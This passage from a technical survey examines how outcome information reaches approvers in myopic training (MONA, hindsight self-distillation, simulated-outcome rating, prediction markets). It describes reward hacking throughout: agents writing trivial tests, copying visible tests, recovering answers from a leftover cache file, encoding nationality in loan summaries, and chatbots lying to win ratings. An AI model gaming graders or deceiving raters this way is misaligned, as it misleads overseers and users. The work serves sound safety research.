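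Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, using Qwen3-8B. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9 percent to 48.8 percent, while GRPO reached 41.2 percent. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs. SDPO can also learn before the first success. On nine problems that the model almost never solved, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

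After 60 training steps, the student reached 39.9 percent accuracy when its teacher was shown only the test output, 42.6 percent when the teacher was shown only a successful program, and 48.3 percent when it was shown both. The student writes the successful program, which is labeled a correct solution in the prompt. If that program passed by exploiting a gap in the tests, the teacher would be shown a hack as an example of a correct answer.

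In these single-turn tasks, the student writes one program and the environment responds once. If the whole program counts as one step, SDPO passes no credit between steps and is ordinary outcome learning with a more detailed signal. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026), when a program runs but fails a test, another model compares its execution with that of a reference solution and finds the span of code where they first differ. Each of the n tokens in that span gets a score of A/n, where A is the program's GRPO score, and the other tokens get zero. The total is always A, so this method also only moves credit around within one response. It raised accuracy on the HumanEval coding benchmark from 79.0 to 82.1 percent and took 18 percent more time.

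In a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation, the teacher sees a verified reference solution r in place of test output. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) gives its loss as the average over tokens of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Nothing the student writes can change r, which was also true of the reference answers that human annotators saw. The score of an early token also doesn't depend on how the student's attempt ends.

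### Many turns, with an update at each

Hübotter and colleagues left multi-turn tasks to future work, and others soon took them up. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, let the agent finish a task and then have the same model read the whole run and its outcome. For each turn, the model writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong and may suggest a better action. The teacher's input for turn t consists of the conversation so far, the tool's reply to that turn's action, the final outcome and the diagnosis for that turn. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for that turn.

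Each update is local, and the teacher never sees a later action. But the diagnosis depends on everything that happened later, so the causal diagram contains the path

$$a_t\rightarrow\text{later turns}\rightarrow\text{outcome}\rightarrow\text{diagnosis}_t\rightarrow\text{score of }a_t$$

In the coding example, the model might read that the code failed half of the thorough tests and write that simpler tests would have been better. The teacher would then make trivial tests more likely. This restores the long horizon even though no reward passes between turns.

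Liu and colleagues also trained agents with less information in the teacher's prompt, which gives a rare estimate of how much hindsight helps. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on shop and airline customer-service tasks and on WebShop. The agents in the first two columns trained only on the shop tasks. Most rows are based on one training run each.

| What the teacher sees | Shop service | Airline service | WebShop |
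|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Tool's reply to the present action | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Final outcome | 28.2% | 13.0% | 33.9% |
| Diagnosis written in hindsight | 33.9% | 18.5% | 63.1% |
| All three | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |
| A successful run by another model | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| No teacher (GRPO) | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |

The setup in the second row comes close to Shah's advice to show an approver only the next state. It achieves 3.2 of the full method's 7.7-point gain on shop service, 0.5 of 7.6 points on airline service and 15.7 of 47 points on WebShop. Most of the benefit therefore comes from information about later turns. The comparison may overstate how much hiding that information reduces the gain, because the restricted teacher wasn't asked to forecast how useful the action would be, which is an important part of MONA.

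The tool's reply was often not enough for the teacher to identify the mistake. In one shop task, the agent invented a customer's name, searched for it, and got the reply that no such user existed. A teacher that saw only this reply mostly objected to the name. The diagnosis directed the teacher to the real mistake, which was choosing that search tool without asking the customer. However, one of the researchers checked 75 diagnoses and judged only 58.6 percent correct. A recurring fault was blaming the agent for not using information that appeared only later.

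The full method took about half as many GPU-hours as GRPO on the shop tasks, because it needed one attempt per task instead of eight.

Li and colleagues use the GRPO score to determine whether an action becomes more or less likely. A teacher with hindsight adjusts only the size of the change, apart from a small extra loss that pulls actions toward the teacher's choices. With a teacher that saw only the environment's immediate response, success was 14.7 points higher than with GRPO on ALFWorld and 16 points higher on WebShop. Training still accounts for the final outcome because the GRPO score for every action reflects the final reward.

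The same is true of Cursor's commercial coding model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the turn where the model made a mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint lists the available tools. Training then moves the model toward the choice it makes when it can see the hint. Writing this hint requires only the error from that step, but Cursor also uses ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole run, which can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

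*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) introduces a training objective that adds another way for information to pass between turns. The paper proves that earlier self-distillation losses can settle on a worse policy than necessary, even when the teacher earns more reward than the student. The new objective avoids this problem. Its gradient over a whole sequence also adjusts earlier decisions based on later disagreements between student and teacher, so the updates are no longer local.

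### When a teacher knows too much

Researchers in this field use "information leakage" to mean that the teacher acts on facts the student lacks, and the student learns to act as if it had them. This is a different problem from an outcome leak. It explains the poor result for the teacher that saw another model's successful run. That teacher rewarded the student for copying actions from the run even when they did not suit the student's situation. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) also found that agents trained this way acted confidently without evidence and could end up worse than before training.

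Results can also get worse on single responses. In *CEPO* (2026), both On-Policy Self-Distillation and SDPO scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* looked at the point in code where student and teacher disagreed most. That point fell on text unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments, in 45 to 71 percent of cases, and was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9 percent. Test output doesn't always help. On a benchmark of GPU programs, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports 30.4 percent for self-distillation without execution feedback and 26.3 percent with it.

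*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) ranks the information given to teachers by how much it presupposes the solution, and places a full worked solution among the riskiest. Ranking the same information by how much it leaks the outcome would give a different order, because the agent can't manipulate a fixed solution. A pass or fail result reveals little about the solution but depends on everything the agent did.

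### Kinds of test information in coding tasks

A coding approver could see several kinds of test information, which differ in how far the agent's earlier steps can influence them.

| Information | What earlier steps can change | Can it credit an early step for a later result? |
|---|---|---|
| Error message from the present step | The files and settings the step runs in | No |
| Tests fixed in advance | Nothing, unless the agent can edit the tests | Only if someone runs them on later code |
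| Tests the agent wrote | The tests themselves | Yes, if they grade later code |
| Final pass or fail | The code, and sometimes the tests or the grader | Yes |

In the coding example, an error message from the test-writing step could reveal a typing mistake but not how well the later code would do, so the approver's ratings would stay at 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for trivial ones. If the final result comes from the agent's own tests, trivial tests still earn the higher total. If it comes from fixed tests, and the code passes 70 percent of them whichever tests the agent wrote, adding 0.7 to each rating gives 1.6 and 1.5, so the agent writes thorough tests. The final result still adds to the first step's reward, but writing trivial tests no longer raises that result.

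An agent can exploit fixed tests when it can read them. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trained a small coding model with GRPO on prompts that contained the tests. The model copied the tests into its code and reached a pass rate of 92 percent, but only 1.8 percent on a second measure that copying did not satisfy. Hidden tests expose this kind of hack. In *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 programs by a trained model and found hacks in 60, mostly stored answers to the sample inputs, and 59 of those 60 programs failed every hidden test. Tests can also be wrong, and *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models often changed correct programs to satisfy incorrect tests.

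Developers can limit what earlier steps do to the tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a repair agent against a generated test that stays fixed. The agent gets no reward if it makes forbidden changes to tests, and it earns less for passing only the generated test than for a fully correct repair. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the agent's final changes in a separate environment, so that nothing else the agent altered can affect the grader. The developers also removed later commits that might reveal the solution, and gave zero reward to passing programs that a judge identified as hacks. These measures protect the grader, but every step that led to the final result still receives the reward for it.

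Cursor reports hacks that got around such precautions. In one, its model found a leftover cache file, worked out the format and recovered the signature of a function it was supposed to rebuild. This probably took several steps, so training on the final result could reinforce all of them. Cursor doesn't attribute these hacks to its hints.

No published study appears to have measured whether judges or teachers with hindsight make multi-step reward hacking more common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simple Good or Bad labels reduce the risk of reward hacking, but they don't report testing this. Hübotter and colleagues measured accuracy on a larger set of tests than they used in training, which guards against programs that merely store the training answers, but their tasks had only one turn. Researchers can't detect a harmful hack in the customer-service tasks either, because the measured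 result is also the designers' goal, as in ALFWorld. They could detect one in the test-writing task that Farquhar and colleagues built if they trained one agent with a teacher that sees only the present step's output and another with a teacher that also sees a diagnosis written in hindsight.

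## Approval based on simulated or forecast consequences

Showing raters the consequences of an action can also make training safer. People who rate an AI assistant's advice as soon as they receive it have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence their guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that assistants became more honest when raters saw a simulated result of the advice before rating it. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), conflicts with MONA's rule that approval must not depend on observed consequences.

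### Rating advice after a simulated purchase

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and a shop's chatbot can see that none of the three on offer is 8K. If the chatbot claims that one is, the customer buys it and rates the chatbot highly, then discovers the mistake at home. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, would reinforce the false claim.

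Liang and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between two averages. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what the customer does next. Let U(s, z) be the benefit the customer can expect if the true state of the world is s. An immediate rating and a rating in hindsight then correspond to

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]\qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

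b(z) is the customer's belief about the products, which the conversation has shaped. P comes from a world model, a language model that simulates what happens after the purchase. Suppose a television has a 30 percent chance of meeting the customer's need, and a purchase is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot that convinces the customer that the chance is 90 percent scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 immediately but 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 in hindsight. Talking the customer out of buying scores 0 either way. The chatbot can't influence P as long as the world model isn't given the conversation, though it can still influence what the customer buys.

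The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each setting, the chatbot could look up eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. A language model with 70 billion parameters played the customer. It talked to two chatbots, made its decisions, was told how they turned out, and chose the chatbot that had served it better. Each setting had 10,000 such comparisons for training. The true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase did not meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

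In the shop, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. No purchase has a utility below −1, so at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight ratings gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, it was less accurate, but utility still reached 0.12.

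Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a slightly larger chatbot, trained in one of the two ways. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
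| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they learned the result. Hindsight training on the shop alone also helped beyond shopping, raising average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50. Training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same shop data, examined what immediate ratings teach. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest item had the desired feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Before RLHF, the chatbot claimed the feature was present in 11.8 percent of cases where it was absent and 20.9 percent where it was unknown. After RLHF, the rates were 67.9 and 84.5 percent. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it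 gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting what it believed, and had not become much more confused about the facts.

### What hindsight does to single-step and multi-step hacks

In their paper's reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues point out that a false claim about a television is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. They accept that hindsight can address such hacks but argue that it brings back the incentive for multi-step ones. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they expect it to be safer to keep approval based on foresight and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers AI assistance. Their evidence is the loan experiment, where approval based on a frozen model's decision led the agent to slant its summaries.

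Hindsight avoids one danger in the shop because nothing the chatbot says can change a television's resolution. The world model can therefore ignore the conversation when it simulates the product. An agent that edits files or writes tests changes the world that the simulator has to predict, so the simulator must take the agent's actions into account. This gives the agent a way to influence the simulated result.

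An invented two-step version of the shop shows both effects. The assistant first helps the customer list requirements, then recommends an item, and the simulation reports whether the item meets the list. A complete list deserves an approval of 0.9, but the recommended item meets it only half the time. A list without the difficult requirements deserves 0.8, and the item always meets it. Hindsight discourages false claims in the second step, because the simulation exposes them. But if the trainer also adds the simulated result to the score for the list, the incomplete list gets 1.8 and the complete one averages 1.4, so the assistant learns to leave out the difficult requirements.

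The theory behind hindsight simulation points the same way. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N further steps, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 99 without hindsight, about 36 with 100 steps and 0.65 with 500. This is good news if the rater judges outcomes by the user's real interests, as the theorem assumes. If the rater overrates the result of a hack, longer hindsight brings the training signal closer to the full-horizon incentive to carry it out.

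No study appears to have tested the two methods on the same task. The advice tasks have no known multi-step hack, and Liang and colleagues leave longer, multi-stage processes to future work. The tasks Farquhar and colleagues built have no customers whose expectations an agent could inflate.

The shop results also don't show how hindsight compares with well-informed foresight, because the customers who gave immediate ratings had less information than the chatbot. An approver with access to the product table could reject a false claim about resolution without simulating a purchase, and could see that a claim about an unspecified feature had no basis. Such an approver would be much closer to what MONA assumes. Informed approval is harder where no table of facts exists. Heath suggests using MONA for content recommendation, but thinks the core difficulty there is getting approval to measure real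 value to users and not just their engagement.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. Approval based on simulations ranks fourth if the overseer completes the task in the simulation and fifth if the AI does. With a perfect simulator, the fifth method creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. A simulator that leaves out parts of the real environment gives the agent no incentive to exploit those parts, which rules out some hacks. But the researchers note that developers could get the same protection by running ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

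### When a forecast equals an action value

An approver can also ask a forecaster how an action will turn out. Let R be the total reward from the present step onward and π the policy the agent will follow. A forecast that makes full use of the state s and the action a is

$$f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R\mid s,a\big]=Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The forecast quantity is the action value by definition, so an approver who uses the forecast as the score gives the agent the same signal as an exact critic. The approver can score the action before anyone sees what it leads to, so Theorem 3.1 still holds. But the one-step learner still pursues the outcome, as it did when approval came from a table of optimal values.

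The forecast has to be informative as well as calibrated. Someone who always forecasts the long-run average is calibrated, because the forecasts match the observed frequencies, but these forecasts don't distinguish one action from another.

In the coding example, suppose the agent writes trivial tests half the time, so that the code reward averages 0.75. A forecaster recognizes the kind of test in a fraction w of cases and correctly forecasts 1 for trivial tests or 0.5 for thorough ones. In the other cases it forecasts 0.75. This forecaster is calibrated for any w. Its forecasts average 0.75 + 0.25w for trivial tests and 0.75 − 0.25w for thorough ones, a difference of 0.5w. If the approver adds the forecast to its usual ratings of 0.8 for trivial tests and 0.9 for thorough ones, trivial tests score higher on average once w exceeds 0.2, so the hack returns even if the forecaster recognizes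 the kind of test in only slightly more than one case in five.

Forecasters usually become accurate by learning from results. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay according to what happens, so those who predict well make money and gain influence over later prices. Results from earlier attempts therefore affect the scores of later ones, as they do when developers fit a process reward model to final answers. If the agent's behavior changes, the traders adjust, so the market works like a scorer that developers keep refitting.

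### Traders who notice a hidden signal

Farquhar and colleagues use the loan task to explain how a market could mislead an approver. The traders might notice that a summary contains hidden information about nationality and predict a high reward for the agent, without pointing out that nobody intended this. The approver would then give the summary a high score and reinforce a hack without understanding it.

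The signal can be subtle. In one pair of summaries from the experiment, the applicants differed only in nationality. The Welsh applicant's summary described the loan as small relative to income, while the English applicant's added that the very low disposable income needed careful consideration.

Suppose a contract pays 1 if the agent's loan decision agrees with the label. After a neutral summary, a decision based on cash flow agrees 70 percent of the time, so the contract is worth 0.70. If the agent's decisions follow the slanted wording perfectly, the contract is worth 1. A trader who spots the pattern can buy at 0.70 and earn 0.30 per contract, and this buying pushes the price up. On the task's reward scale, approval then rises from 0.4 to 1.

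The trader could learn from past summaries and settled contracts that doubtful wording is correlated with rejection, without knowing that nationality is involved. The trader has no reason to tell anyone, because others would then compete for the same profit.

This is a thought experiment, and nobody appears to have run such a market on the loan task. The frozen-model experiment supports only part of it, because the approval there came from a model making the decision rather than from traders paid for accuracy.

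If the contract paid only for decisions that ignored nationality, traders would have no reason to reward slanted summaries. But someone would have to judge whether each decision did ignore it, and MONA is meant for cases where overseers can't reliably detect the hack.

### What forecasters are paid for

An approver who relies on a stronger predictor also has to make sure the predictor reports honestly. Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, where an organizer runs a separate prediction market for each available action and chooses the action with the best forecast. Only the market for the chosen action can pay out on a result. The organizer cancels the others because nobody learns what those actions would have led to.

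Choosing actions based on forecasts can give forecasters a reason to mislead. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives an example. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give A a 60 percent chance and B an 80 percent chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast below 70 percent, the manager hires A and the expert earns money for improving A's forecast, while the false forecast for B is never tested because B isn't hired.

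Chen and colleagues solve this by choosing actions partly at random and adjusting the payments. Let d_a be the probability of taking action a, and E[s_a] the expected score of the forecast for a if the manager takes that action. Dividing each payment by d_a gives an expected total of

$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{1}{d_a}\,\mathbb{E}[s_a]=\sum_a \mathbb{E}[s_a]$$

The forecaster's score is divided by the probability of the chosen action, so an action with a 1 percent chance earns 100 times the usual score when it is chosen. The probabilities cancel in the expected score, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty about every action require each action to have some chance of being taken. For an AI agent, this would mean occasionally carrying out actions that everyone expects to be harmful.

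An approver can avoid this problem by letting the agent act first and then asking for a forecast for that action only. The contract then always pays out, and the forecast can't change the action the agent has taken. The problem returns if the approver compares several proposed actions, carries out the one with the best forecast, and trains the agent on the forecasts for all of them.

Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this kind of training could teach a model to propose actions whose results are easy to predict. In the coding example, suppose the forecaster predicts whether the code will pass every test, and earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Code passes the trivial tests every time, so an honest forecast earns log 1 = 0. It passes the thorough tests half the time, so an honest forecast earns log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The forecaster therefore has an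 incentive to favor trivial tests, even without any stake in the agent's reward.

Hudson proposes rewarding each of two forecasters with its own score minus the other's. Steering the choice toward a predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, forecasters trained this way did not become manipulative, and the decision maker's results kept improving during training. Forecasters trained on ordinary accuracy scores learned to manipulate the choice, and the decision maker's results leveled off earlier.

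Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained artificial forecasters on the payments from a simulated decision market. The forecasters quickly learned to report accurately when the market chose actions partly at random. They became manipulative when the market always chose the action with the best forecast, although the decisions often remained surprisingly good.

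These remedies assume that forecasters care only about their payments. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have a personal interest in the decision. An AI forecaster that shared the agent's goals would be such an expert.

Honest forecasts would still leak outcome information, however. In the coding example, an honest forecaster reports that trivial tests lead to more code reward, and that information favors the hack. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* reaches a related result for an expert whose recommendation the client always follows. To get honest recommendations, the client must in effect give or sell the expert shares in the result. If the client measures the result with a flawed reward, the expert profits from recommending the hack.

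### Whether a person can understand the path

Farquhar and colleagues have taken different positions on prediction markets. Their January 2025 blog post lists prediction markets and large forecasting exercises among the permitted sources of approval, and excludes step scores worked out backward from results. In their paper, they also permit prediction markets, but they rank delegation to a stronger predictor third of the six methods and give the loan example as a warning. About three months after publishing the paper, they wrote that an approver must not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to predict the future and then rate the result.

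The first statement is mainly about observation, and a market meets that standard because it sets a price before anyone sees what the action leads to. In the later warning, which is about understanding, the researchers say that information about the future should reach the agent only by paths that a trusted person can imagine and approve of. A reader of the blog post had already objected that traders might correctly guess that a plan will work without knowing how. One of the researchers agreed that, with a prediction market, it would no longer be accurate to say that individual people understand the strategy.

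The newer standard handles the loan example well if someone tells the approver how the summary affects the loan decision. An approver who learns that doubtful wording leads to rejected loan applications, and that the wording depends on the applicant's nationality, would reject the summary. A market price doesn't include this explanation. The approver could ask a research team to explain its forecast, but would have to find the right trader to learn the reasons for a price.

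Letting forecasts lower a score but never raise it ensures that the approver always has an independent reason for approving, but it can still favor the worse action. In the coding example, thorough tests get the lower of 0.9 and 0.5, while trivial tests get the lower of 0.8 and 1, so trivial tests win by 0.8 to 0.5. The approver understood and approved of both kinds of test, but the forecast lowered the score of the better one because it is harder to pass.

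It is more promising to show the approver the forecasters' reasons but hide their numbers. The approver might learn, for example, that a test contains a mistake, and could check this before changing the score. But forecasters choose which reasons to give, and a trader could believe that a slanted summary succeeded because it was clear. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk when the agent explains its own action, since these explanations can make single-step hacks more likely.

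One commenter on the blog post proposed a procedure for applying the standard to long chains of reasoning. Two AI models debate which of two possible next steps is better, and a person judges the debate. The person should prefer several small steps that make sense to one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. The debaters can point out that a step seems irrelevant and might hide a message. A model trained to imitate the person's judgments then provides the approval. The commenter acknowledged that this works only if the agent can't easily mislead the person and the debaters together, and that very long chains might confuse the person completely.

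Developers could also look for forecasts that the stated reasons don't explain. In the loan task, the reasons in a neutral summary justify an expected reward of at most 0.4, so a forecast of 1 should alert the approver. The designers know this limit only because they generated the data. In most tasks, the approver would have to estimate it. A large gap between the forecast and that estimate could also come from a good idea that the approver has missed, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

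Applying the standard therefore requires judging how much understanding is enough, and the researchers give no way to measure it. A person's feeling of understanding is a poor measure, because the agent earns approval by producing that feeling. The loan task would allow a better test. One group of approvers could score summaries using only a forecaster's numbers, a second using only the forecaster's reasons, and a third without a forecaster. Researchers could then train an agent on each group's scores, change the nationality in the applications, and see which agents' decisions change.

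## Which outcome information an approver can be given

An approver can be given a forecaster's number, a forecaster's reasons, an error message, a reference answer or a record of past results, and each provides different information about the future. Farquhar and colleagues ordered the main ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on the outcome the agent achieves. Their ordering fits most of the experiments, but it leaves out several things that determine whether outcome information does harm.

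### From the approver's own prediction to replaying the task

The ranking runs from safest to least safe.

| Rank | How the approver scores an action | Tests for multi-step hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves if the action would help | Only an idealized version, in the gridworld |
| 2 | Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Agents did not learn the hacks |
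| 3 | Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | None |
| 4 | Finishes the task in an accurate simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The hack came back when a frozen model took the approver's place |
| 5 | Lets the agent finish the task in an accurate simulator, and scores the consequences | None |
| 6 | Lets the agent finish the task in reality, and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Equivalent to ordinary training, which produced the hacks |

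Rank 1 is very restrictive because the approver has to be able to carry out the whole plan. Rank 2 is less restrictive, since people can often judge a plan they could not have made or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect rank 2 to be the right choice in many cases.

They conjecture that, with perfect optimization, more dependence on outcomes brings higher observed reward and lower safety. They call the order rough and leave mapping it in a realistic setting to others. Heath reads the conjecture as a stronger claim, that safety declines at every step. He lists experiments on ranks 4 and 5 as future work.

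There is less evidence for rank 2 than the table suggests. Farquhar and colleagues say their main experiments used it, but the test-writing approver rated only validity and correctness, and the loan monitor looked only for nationality. Neither tried to predict how useful a step would be. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for keeping outcomes out of the scores than for anyone's ability to forecast usefulness.

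The ranks differ in where the approver's information comes from and in who finishes the task. Ranks 1 and 4 assume that the approver finishes it, while ranks 2, 5 and 6 assume that the agent does. An approver with perfect foresight would give the same scores at ranks 1 and 4, provided both used the same reward. Moving from rank 1 to rank 4 therefore adds only information the approver could not have foreseen, and an outcome leak begins with that information.

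This order does not always hold. Liang and colleagues made chatbots more honest by showing raters simulated outcomes, which worked because the lies in their task were single-step hacks. And if the final reward measures exactly what the designers want, even rank 6 gives the agent no reason to do anything they don't want.

### Five questions about a source of information

Five questions separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones better than a single scale does:

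1. Does the information depend on what this action leads to?
2. How many steps ahead does it reach?
3. Who does it assume will finish the task?
4. Can the agent influence the measure of the outcome?
5. Do developers refit the approver as the agent changes?

A simple inequality connects the answers. Let A be the approval that an action would get without outcome information, O the measured outcome that follows it, and w the weight that the outcome has in the final score. A one-step learner prefers the first step of a hack to a good action if

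$$w\,(O_{\text{hack}}-O_{\text{good}})>A_{\text{good}}-A_{\text{hack}}$$

In the coding example, this gives the earlier threshold of w = 0.2.

Only information that depends on the agent's action can make w greater than zero. A test result can change with the action, while a reference answer stays the same whatever the agent does. Checking for this dependence also has to cover the consequences of similar past actions, since a critic's estimate contains information about them.

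An outcome can reward only the hacks within its reach, which depends on both the number of steps it covers and how much the agent can do in each step. In their blog post *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (2025), Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that rewarding distant outcomes strengthens the incentive to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims that help with almost any task, such as gaining access or resources.

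The outcomes being compared depend on which policy is assumed to take the remaining steps. In Camera Dropbox, replacing a hacking policy with a well-behaved one reversed the order of two moves, even though the reward stayed the same. A commenter on the blog post had proposed a similar method for language models, called incremental steering. A strong model writes one step of reasoning, a frozen weaker model finishes the task, and the strong model gets the resulting reward. The commenter thought this would tie the reward more closely to real results than MONA does, but would need more data and might let the strong model manipulate the weak one into completing a hack. Another commenter thought the weak model would have to reject bad subgoals very reliably. The loan experiment, where a frozen model responded to slanted summaries, suggests that such reliability would be hard to achieve.

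Refitting changes the inequality over time, because O for a hack rises once the agent has learned to complete it.

The agent's influence over the outcome measure matters most in the coding example, because it can change the sign of the left side.

### A leak that does no harm

Suppose a separate team writes hidden tests that the agent cannot read or change. The agent's code passes 60 percent of them when it first writes thorough tests of its own, but only 10 percent when it first writes trivial ones.

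| Score for the agent's tests | Thorough | Trivial | Tests the agent learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | Thorough |
| Approval plus the share of its own tests passed | 1.4 | 1.8 | Trivial |
| Approval plus the share of hidden tests passed | 1.5 | 0.9 | Thorough |

The last row has a complete outcome leak, since the whole later result is added to the first step's score. The leak gives the agent a long-horizon incentive, but that incentive favors code that works, and the lead of thorough tests increases from 0.1 to 0.6.

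An imperfect measure can be enough. If the agent writes a fraction m of the tests that grade the code and the rest are hidden, trivial tests raise the later result by 0.5m − 0.5(1 − m) = m − 0.5. This exceeds the 0.1 lead in approval only when m is above 0.6.

The calculation covers only two actions, and an agent in training may find others. Suppose it writes a test file that also searches the machine for leftover copies of the hidden answers. The approver overlooks the search and gives the file 0.85, and the code then passes every hidden test. The total is 1.85, compared with 1.5 for honest, thorough tests. With approval alone, the file would score 0.85, less than the 0.9 for the honest tests. Cursor's report of a model that recovered a function signature from a leftover cache file suggests the danger is realistic. A leak through hidden tests is harmless only if the agent has no way to cheat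 the tests.

Many tasks also have no equivalent of hidden tests. *MONA Three Month Later*, a 2025 update by the MONA researchers, uses the test-writing task to represent work such as research and complex software development, where people may depend on the agent to specify what counts as success. The information in the third row of the table may not be available for such work.

### Verdicts on six kinds of information

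The verdicts below concern scores that train steps before the last. Rewarding the last step based on the final result, as the MONA experiments did, doesn't create a multi-step incentive, although the agent may still find a single-step hack.

| Information | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer fixed in advance | Give it to the approver if it contains nothing the agent should ignore | The agent cannot change it | Argument. Annotation projects used such answers but did not test for hacks |
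| Immediate next state | Give it to the approver if steps are small | It can reward only what one action completes | Argument from the causal diagram |
| Later states | Withhold them | They let the approver reward preparation for a hack | Argument, supported by the loan experiment with a simulated later step |
| Final test results | Withhold them if the agent can influence the tests. Otherwise use them with care | They pass on any flaw in the tests | Experiments for passing such rewards back directly. Argument for hidden tests |
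| Statistics from past tasks | Give general facts, but not the average reward that followed each kind of action | Average rewards are value estimates | Argument. The gridworld pilot was inconclusive |
| Critic's estimate | Withhold it unless its values assume a well-behaved policy | It contains the rewards still to come | Proof for exact values, and a gridworld experiment for safe ones |

The condition on reference answers comes from the loan task, where the fixed labels matched nationality. An approver who saw the label while rating a summary might prefer wording that favored that label. The agent could infer the label from the applicant's nationality and supply that wording, which would be a single-step hack.

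Statistics about past work range from harmless to dangerous. An approver can usefully know that programmers often forget to test empty lists, but not that agents which wrote short test files earned twice the reward, because an approver who acts on that fact becomes a critic. The danger also depends on whether the agents that produced the data were already hacking, as it does with the gridworld trajectories.

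An approver can still reason about the future when the verdict is "withhold", for example by marking down trivial tests because they will probably lead to careless code.

### Slow leaks through selection

Developers can also pass outcome information to an agent without showing any to the approver. Suppose they write several rubrics for rating steps, train an agent with each, and keep the rubric whose agent earned the most reward. They have then chosen the rubric by its results, even if the rubric never mentions them. The same thing happens when developers use results to choose among approvers, saved checkpoints of an agent, or settings such as the optimization horizon. The case against these choices rests on argument and simple arithmetic, not experiments.

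Choosing one of N candidates conveys at most log₂N bits of information. Picking the best of eight rubrics conveys at most 3 bits, so doing it every week for a year conveys at most 156. That is slow compared with training directly on 10,000 pass-or-fail results, which can convey up to 10,000 bits, but a few bits may be enough for a hack.

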